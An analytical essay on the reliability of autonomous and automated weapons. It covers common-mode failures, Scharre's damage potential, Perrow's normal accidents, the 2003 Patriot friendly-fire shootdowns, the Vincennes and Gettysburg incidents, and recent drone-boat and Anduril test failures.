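Relays stick and chips burn out more or less at random. One drone's failed relay is little evidence that the next drone's will fail, unless both came from a bad batch. Other failures recur whenever the same conditions do, such as those caused by an old map, a coding error or a classifier that confuses tractors with tanks. These may look random to someone who doesn't know the conditions. A lost communications link can be either kind of failure. A loose antenna affects one drone, but a jammer can cut off every drone in a valley, and all of them will respond in the same way.

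Spare parts don't fix a recurring flaw, just as they wouldn't have fixed the tower gun's specification. Repeated observations may not help either. Taking ten pictures helps if one is blurred, but a classifier that has learned to mistake muddy tractors for tanks may label all ten "tank".

Recurring flaws also make common-mode failures possible. Suppose an army flies 100 drones every night, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. On average, one drone will fail each night (100 × 0.01 = 1). Some nights there will be no failures and on others two or three, but the chance of ten or more in a night is only about 1 in 13 million.

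Suppose instead that all 100 drones share the same flaw, and that the conditions that trigger it occur on 1 per cent of nights. The expected number of failures is still one a night, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. But all 100 drones fail together on one night in 100, and none fail on the other 99.

After fifty nights, the first army will have seen about fifty failures and will know roughly what to expect. There is a 60 per cent chance that the second army will have seen none, in which case it may well believe that it has the better drones. A clean record over a few weeks is therefore poor evidence that a fleet has no shared flaw.

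Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases. The harvest may begin in one valley and not the next, so only some of the drones meet the tractors. Once engineers have found a shared flaw, however, they can repair every drone with a single correction.

Something close to the second case happened to the American F-22 fighter. According to a retired general whom Scharre cites, eight F-22s were on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific when they crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The date line's location was well known, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Backups can also share a weakness. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

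Scharre argues that people offer some protection against such mass failures because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. This is broadly right, though human errors aren't fully independent. Soldiers who have had the same training or use the same old map can be wrong together. Even then, one of them may notice that ambulances are parked outside a supposed ammunition store.

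### How much damage one failure can do

Scharre focused more on the consequences of failure than on its frequency. He assumed that an autonomous weapon usually works and can comply with the law, and asked how much harm a malfunctioning one could do before someone corrected it. He called this the weapon's "damage potential", which depends on its warhead, the number of shots it carries, its speed and range, and the time before a person can intervene.

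He compared four weapons that attack radars, and supposed that all of them used the same sensor and the same targeting program:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already has reason to attack. If the program mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can do harm only if such a radar lies within its narrow field of view. The operator can then stop firing more of them.
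- The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches for a radar and then dives into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. It has far more chances to find a wrong target, and its operator may be unable to recall it. But it can hit only one.
- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target can search just as widely, but the person can refuse, or stop all further attacks after the first mistake.
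- A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could go on attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

The same error could destroy one radar or many. Scharre concluded that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent weapon that needs human approval, and that an army must add up this potential across every copy in operation.

This does not show that autonomous weapons do more harm on average. Scharre accepts that they might fail less often than weapons under human control. An autonomous drone that fails a tenth as often as a human-controlled one but kills ten times as many people per failure causes the same number of deaths on average. Scharre is concerned about rare disasters, such as a fleet that turns on its own side or starts a war during a crisis. Many people would reasonably make some sacrifice to avoid such disasters even if the averages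 were equal.

His comparison also supports setting limits beforehand. The Harpy does less damage than the last drone because it has only one warhead, whether or not anyone is watching it. This support for limits is separate from any evidence that supervisors are good at stopping attacks.

### Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that engineers cannot prevent every failure in some systems by removing causes one at a time. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and "tightly coupled", so a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought better design could make accidents in such systems rarer but could not rule them out.

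His main example, which Scharre retells, was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars. Each fault was simple and would have been easy to prevent.

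Perrow argues that nobody can list the dangerous combinations in advance, so nobody can be confident about how often they will occur. This point is more important than the one people often cite him for, that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, which is true of every machine. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

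Other researchers studied organisations that have had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. According to this "high-reliability" school, these organisations put safety first, train constantly, install backups, and treat every small error as a warning. The US Navy's submarines are probably the best evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. It then began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003, according to an admiral's testimony to Congress, it had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

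UNIDIR doubted that these methods would carry over to autonomous weapons. An army has aims besides safety. For instance, a commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, and so give up the chance to watch the weapon and shut it down. Commanders also won't want a weapon so predictable that the enemy can easily counter it. Engineers also find it hard to understand why a classifier made a mistake, which makes it harder to learn from the mistake.

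UNIDIR added that backups can cause accidents by giving a system more parts that can affect each other and by encouraging people to take risks. The drone's operator may look less carefully at each picture because the map is supposed to catch mistakes, while the engineers who maintain the map may assume that the operator will catch them. For similar reasons, UNIDIR thought that pairing people with machines would not be enough to prevent lethal accidents. It suggested that states could ban autonomous weapons as a precaution, or suspend their introduction until agreeing on safety standards.

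Scharre accepted that SUBSAFE works but thought it effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon to the same standard across many countries' armed forces. Russian and Soviet submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, so even navies that operate similar submarines do not all meet that standard.

The submarine record is strong evidence against fatalism about accidents. Losses fell from one every three years to almost none, and that matters even if the risk never reaches zero. Perrow's theory fits some autonomous weapons much better than others. UNIDIR thought autonomous weapons in general were likely to be complex and tightly coupled, though elsewhere in the same paper it said this only of "at least some" of them. The tower gun that shot the villagers was a simple machine that followed a bad rule, and someone could have foreseen that people might run from a fire. A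 hundred drones that share reports while an enemy jams them fit the theory better.

Careful organisations also rely on people who notice small errors and report them before they grow. A submarine's crew could drown if the vessel fails, so they have strong reason to report a leaking seal. An autonomous munition has nobody aboard to notice a fault, and if it dives into the wrong radar fifty kilometres away, it destroys itself and quite possibly the only evidence of what it misidentified as a target.

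## What do accidents with automated air defences show?

Accidents with air-defence batteries are easier to investigate than those with munitions that destroy themselves, because the battery usually survives and its crew can describe what they saw. The best-documented accidents involve the Patriot, an American system that shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

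A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the radar picture. Its computer compares each object's flight path with stored descriptions and labels it, for example as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

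*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A Patriot in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon with a supervisor, much like the tower gun that waits ten seconds.

### The British Tornado

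In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

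The inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. It was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. Another was a fault in the Tornado's IFF, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. (The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, but it meant that the soldiers were cut off from their headquarters, not that the computer was in charge.)

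The crew had less independent evidence to check than it might seem, because the missing IFF reply was one of the criteria the computer used to identify a hostile missile. A soldier who saw the missile symbol and then found that the object had not answered might think that two separate pieces of evidence agreed, when the symbol already depended partly on the missing reply.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the crew.

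It is not entirely clear whether a soldier had to approve the shot or merely failed to stop it. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but according to American accounts, crews in this war ran the Patriot largely automatically. Either way, someone had about a minute to prevent the attack.

### The American F-16 and the Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that the pilot destroyed the battery, whereas Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a bombed radar. The official American summary covers the incident in one sentence and leaves out what the Patriot crew saw, what they could check and how long they had. A stop button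 would not have helped, because the Patriot put its own crew in danger by tracking the wrong aircraft, without ever firing.

The third case followed an attempt to add human control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

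On 2 April electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, and the first available launcher fired.

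The missile used its own seeker to find its target as it drew near. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it instead hit an F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. In his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003).

The official explanation is somewhat different. A 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database reports that, according to US Central Command, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found breaches of standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not specify them. Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He and the investigators could both be right if the training had departed from the written procedures. If interference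 did cause the false track, all three posts could have been looking at it, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed.

None of these accounts states how much time the crew that fired on the F/A-18 had. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and doubted that the launch crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

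The standby rule was sensible but badly implemented. It required a person to give an order before a launch, but the order, "ready", sounded like an instruction to prepare. In semi-automatic mode, the same misunderstanding would not have led to a launch unless an operator had also authorised the attack.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so Hawley thought the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles for it to stop.

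### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq and judged its missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The board traced the shootdowns to three shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the different air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot operated largely automatically and soldiers were trained to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

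These figures can make the Patriot look either dangerous or very safe. It attacked nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of its attacks were mistakes (2 ÷ 11 = 0.18). Ding gets 25 per cent by including the F-16, which the Patriot did not fire at. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights (41,000 ÷ 2), a gap like the one in the tower gun's figures. The rate per flight matters to a pilot judging the danger of flying, but a soldier deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen needs something closer to the share of attacks that were mistakes.

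The board called for more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say without slowing the decision much, according to SpaceNews. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that changes would slow future operations, and said the Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

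A spokesman for Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the board's report had validated that the system performed as designed. This may well be true in the case of the Tornado, whose flight met the computer's criteria for a missile. The problem was that a Tornado could meet those criteria, which nobody had wanted, so better maintenance of the Patriot would not have solved it.

### How the crews came to trust the computer

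Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. By his account, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of a mistaken launch would have been acceptable. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues found its automatic rules too "brittle" for that setting, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

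That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which were too fast for people to engage step by step. Critics later disputed how many missiles it had hit, but the Army thought it had worked very well, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992, Hawley wrote a working paper warning about overreliance on automation, but the Army ignored the warning.

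After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought it was unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant in this way. When something happened, the soldiers would have to work out what was going on before they could intervene usefully, and that would take most of the minute.

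Hawley also blamed the training, which had emphasised drills over judgement. A soldier who has only practised the steps for firing at a missile doesn't know when to doubt that the target is a missile. Official policy required "positive human control", but nobody had defined it clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

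The Army began teaching soldiers to question the computer's labels and added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's account deserves a lot of weight because he gave his warning eleven years before the accidents. One of the Army's own investigators later told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything. Still, Hawley admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when. He also does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on checking each one may let some through.

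### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years before the Patriot accidents, the crew of an American warship made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies objects automatically. According to the official investigation, which Ding summarises, Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after first detecting the airliner. Unlike the soldiers in Kuwait, who believed a computer that was wrong, the crew of the Vincennes misread a computer that was largely right.

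Aegis could run much of an attack automatically, but people on the Vincennes decided to fire at the airliner, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved it. The case shows that several people with good data and four minutes to decide can still be badly wrong, though it doesn't show that a supervisor with a stop button is useless.

Investigators at first suggested that the crew saw an attack because they expected one. Later analyses put more blame on overload and awkward displays. Someone may have misread the airliner's falling distance as a falling altitude. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number after another American ship, the USS Sides, had entered one for it. The old number then passed to an American naval aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. If so, sailors who asked about the old number would have received accurate figures for the naval aircraft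 instead of the airliner.

### Human error or bad procurement?

Ding argues that both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents stemmed from decisions officials and contractors made years earlier. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which developers write down the requirements, design and build the system, and test it only near the end. By the time soldiers or sailors try the system and complain, it is too late and too expensive to change much.

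Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. He recalled asking in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and losing the argument. The Vincennes crew therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. A General Accounting Office report, based on interviews from before the shootdown, also found that tests of Aegis had serious limitations. For example, crews could often guess when and from where a test attack would come.

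In discussing the Patriot, Ding relies partly on Scharre's finding that tests had already shown the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in the operators' training. This is strong evidence that better procurement could have made the Tornado accident less likely.

It is harder to show that procurement was the main cause. Other crews used the same software without shooting down friendly aircraft, so the software alone cannot explain why these crews did. In the Tornado's case, the other causes include the aircraft's faulty IFF, the missing codes and the communications equipment that had not arrived, none of which resulted from how Raytheon wrote its software. Ding thinks that even experienced operators would probably not have reduced the Patriot's risks by much. But a crew with different training might have waited, and the British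 inquiry concluded that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

Jaffe's display might not have saved the airliner either. If the sailors had misread the altitude, a clear "climbing" sign could have corrected them. But if they were looking at the wrong aircraft's track, the display would have reinforced their belief that the airliner was descending. Ding replies that the software should have warned them when it changed a track number. That is reasonable, but the missing warning is a different flaw, which someone would also have had to foresee.

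Ding's comparison also does not include a similar weapon whose users helped design it early on. His example of success is a flight-planning program from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and he acknowledges that a failure there would have had different consequences.

A Patriot failure from 1991 fits his argument better. A timing error in the software grew as the computer ran, until a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not rush it out because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long. The deaths can be explained without a careless operator or a freak combination of events. A strict limit on running time could have prevented the failure, if someone had told the crew why they needed to restart the computer.

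Procurement and human error can both explain the same accident, since poor design makes some human errors more likely. Official inquiries, however, tend to focus more on the people who were present. Ding counts more than 70 mentions of the captain in the report on the Vincennes and none of RCA.

### The USS Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

Another Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The aircraft were returning to their carrier after strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first missile destroyed one aircraft, whose two crew members ejected just in time, and the second missed the other by one or two aircraft lengths.

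The Gettysburg's IFF and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift in the ship's control room had just started and did not know about the IFF fault. The returning aircraft appeared on their screens as unknown, and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group.

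The captain, rather than Aegis, decided to fire. Automation mattered because he relied on the picture it supplied. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed him most but also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The timing gives little reason to hope that people will notice the first mistake and prevent the next. The two launches came about a minute apart. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible for directing the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times.

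According to The War Zone, a senior naval officer told reporters that the IFF software problem extended beyond the Gettysburg and even beyond cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. Yet U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official announcement, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor teamwork on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and does not mention the equipment.

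Less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 local time, during the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake, and that all six crew members ejected. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites press reports, based on preliminary findings, that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If a pilot did shoot down the F-15s, the incident would reveal very little about autonomous weapons, but it would show that people can also make this mistake repeatedly within a short time.

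### What the accident record leaves out

Nobody can calculate a general accident rate for these weapons, because armed forces do not publish how often they have used them, in which mode, or how many objects the weapons tracked without firing. The 2003 figures are an exception, but they cover one system in about a month of fighting against an enemy that launched few missiles. They may be a poor guide to a war with hundreds of missiles and hardly any friendly aircraft.

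Much of the evidence is also secret. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. Even investigators with full access may not find the cause, as the Board noted in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the 2003 incidents. The cases outsiders know most about are American or involved an ally that held its own inquiry, so they may not be typical. Ding studied only American cases, partly because he could not get the interviews and archives he needed for others.

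The most serious gap is that the record leaves out accidents that supervisors prevented. People were present in all of these cases, which were recorded only because they failed to stop them. Suppose Patriot crews in 2003 had also stopped twenty mistaken attacks. Supervision would then have prevented 20 of 22, or about 91 per cent. If they had stopped none, the figure would be zero. Either way, the published record would show two friendly aircraft shot down and three men dead.

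## What have recent trials and combat use shown about reliability?

Trials could fill some gaps in the accident record, because testers choose the task and can count every attempt, including those a supervisor stopped. Armed forces and manufacturers have tested many new drones, drone boats and munitions in recent years but have published few such counts. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks about failures or from companies' announcements of success.

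### Drone boats

The US Navy wants fleets of uncrewed boats that can move in swarms without human command. It tested several makes in 2025, and at least three of the tests went wrong.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran on Lattice, a program from the American defence company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their instructions and automatically idled, and crews were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

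The other two accidents involved boats from BlackSea Technologies and its rival Saronic. In one, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention. A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat ran into its side and flew over its deck into the water beyond. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision.

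Reuters, which obtained the videos, quotes a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The boats' onboard systems had not communicated properly with the autonomy software, which other companies supplied. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, while the Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. The explanation rests largely on one anonymous source, but it is plausible because systems that work separately can fail when combined.

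The May failure looks like a common-mode failure, since a dozen or more boats stopped on the same occasion. It also shows a problem with using stopping as a fail-safe. Idling was probably the least dangerous thing for each boat to do once it had rejected its instructions, but the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels. In July, it was the stalled boat that was hit. A supervisor with a stop button would have left the boats drifting in much the same way.

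None of these boats attacked anything, so the accidents show little about whether such a boat would choose the right target. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many runs went well.

Another Navy programme has disclosed how often people had to intervene. According to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*, safety staff on board the Navy's larger Overlord prototypes disabled the vessels 13 times during tests in the Pacific. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the Patriot crews of 2003. Some of the 13 interventions may have been unnecessary, and the staff may have missed other occasions when they should have intervened. Being on board also helped them, because they could see what the vessel was about to hit.

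In October 2026 the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai announced a similar trial, in which it and Anduril had tested an uncrewed 368-ton vessel off Long Beach, California. According to The Vanguard USA's *HD Hyundai and Anduril test autonomous USV off Long Beach*, the vessel spent three and a half hours navigating, changing missions, sailing in formation and responding to engine malfunctions, while people on shore monitored it. About 40 American and Korean officials watched. An HD Hyundai executive said the trial had confirmed that the vessel could respond to "various real-world scenarios". The companies also said they had shown a vessel capable of weapons operations, but the scenarios they listed did not include an attack. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes the event as a demonstration, and a single demonstration can show what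 a vessel is able to do but not how often it would fail.

On land, Choi (2026) reports in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Korea uses AI along its border mainly for surveillance, such as analysing camera footage for the 22nd Infantry Division. Two Hanwha companies have set a 2029 target for a weapon that would use AI to detect targets in flight and strike them with suicide drones. Choi warns that imperfect AI could lead to unintended escalation on the peninsula. A surveillance program that mistakes a deer for an infiltrator sends a patrol on an unnecessary hour's walk, but the same mistake in the planned weapon could kill somebody.

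### Anduril's aircraft

Anduril's drones have failed in the air too. In November 2025 a military plane released an Altius, a winged drone that can carry a munition, above Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards, according to an Air Force summary described in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Earlier that year, a Ghost X, a drone resembling a miniature helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The company's interceptor, built to bring down other drones, caused a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon.

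Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted their flights. A spokeswoman said that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that the later Ghost X applied the lessons learned. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the company's Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. Britain's defence ministry, however, told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later delivery of the Altius. Both accounts may be accurate, because the navy received newer drones and wanted them for the Black Sea.

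Anduril answered that Reuters had picked out "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a longer reply, in which the company wrote "we do fail … a lot" and said it ran thousands of tests a year. Anduril gave the example of an Altius trial it had paused because a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. Thirteen US Army units had flown the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year and, according to Anduril, praised its reliability. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people in an industry "look for ways to knock you down" when a newcomer disrupts it.

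Anduril is right that failures in testing are often useful. A developer who never sees one is probably making the tests too easy, and it is far better to discover a bad rotor in Germany than in a war. Neither the two crashes at Eglin nor the company's figures give a failure rate. If the Altius crashed twice in 2,000 hours, that is one crash every 1,000 hours, whereas 40 crashes would mean one every 50. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Anduril has published a similar total for its undersea vehicles, 6,752 hours of mission time according to Baird Maritime's *US Navy and DIU select American firm for XLUUV project*, which doesn't give a failure rate either.

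Reports of success need the same care. *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), an entry in an OECD incident database, includes a headline about a "perfect killstreak" for Lattice in an Army test against drones. A perfect result could mean destroying three drones out of three or three hundred out of three hundred, and the second would be much better evidence. Either way, testers would also have to fly friendly aircraft past the system to find out whether it would attack them.

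### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force is developing jet-powered drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' version, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026. No one was injured, and the Air Force halted flight tests. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink responded, "This is exactly why we test", according to Breaking Defense. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes the crash as an AI malfunction, but investigators had only begun their work, and engine or control-surface failures can also cause crashes.

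Three months later, Anduril's version, the YFQ-44A, located and targeted a "digital threat" by itself and then launched a missile under human supervision, according to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). A target that exists only as data is sensible for an early test and lets engineers check the steps that lead to a launch, but it can't show whether the aircraft's own sensors would distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner.

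Some tests of armed drones don't involve autonomous attacks. At a naval exercise near Hawaii in 2026, the US Navy launched two missiles from an uncrewed sailing vessel. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026) reports that the Navy used its remote engagement system for the launches. If sailors chose the targets, as the system's name suggests, the Navy was testing a remote-controlled weapon, and the test's success isn't evidence for or against the reliability of weapons that select their own targets.

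### Ukrainian drones that steer themselves at the end

In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. The link often fails just before the strike because the drone drops behind trees or buildings or the enemy jams the signal near the target. Some drones therefore carry terminal guidance, a program that steers them over the last stretch. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the program finds it in each new video frame and steers towards it, even without the link.

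A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot selects the target and the program only follows it, but it can still malfunction. Suppose the pilot marks a tank, smoke hides it for a second, and the program starts following a passing van instead. Nobody selected the van, and the pilot can't call off the attack if the drone has lost its link to the pilot.

Measured hit rates are scarce. According to Chomsky, Anduril wrote that jamming early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and drones with the newer software may also have had better cameras or more experienced pilots.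 To isolate the software's effect, testers would have to fly the same drones against the same targets, under the same jamming, with and without autonomous navigation.

Even a properly measured hit rate would show little about how often drones attack the wrong object. It is the number of hits divided by the number of drones launched, and it normally treats whatever the pilot aimed at as the right target. If the pilot mistakes a farmer's van for an army lorry and the drone destroys it, the strike counts as a hit. A drone that misses a tank and lands on a house counts as a miss, just like one that lands in an empty field.

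How often drones hit the marked object is a separate question from how often pilots mark the right one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that pilots mark the wrong object 4 times in 100 and an army launches 100 drones. With a hit rate of 15 per cent, the drones strike 0.6 wrong objects on average (15 × 0.04). With a hit rate of 75 per cent, they strike 3 (75 × 0.04), five times as many, although the pilots are no more careless. Mistakes make up 4 per cent of hits in both cases, so an army that used the better drones to destroy the same number of vehicles with fewer launches would hit no more wrong objects. If the pilots became careless and marked the wrong object 20 times in 100, the better drones' hit rate would still be 75 per cent.

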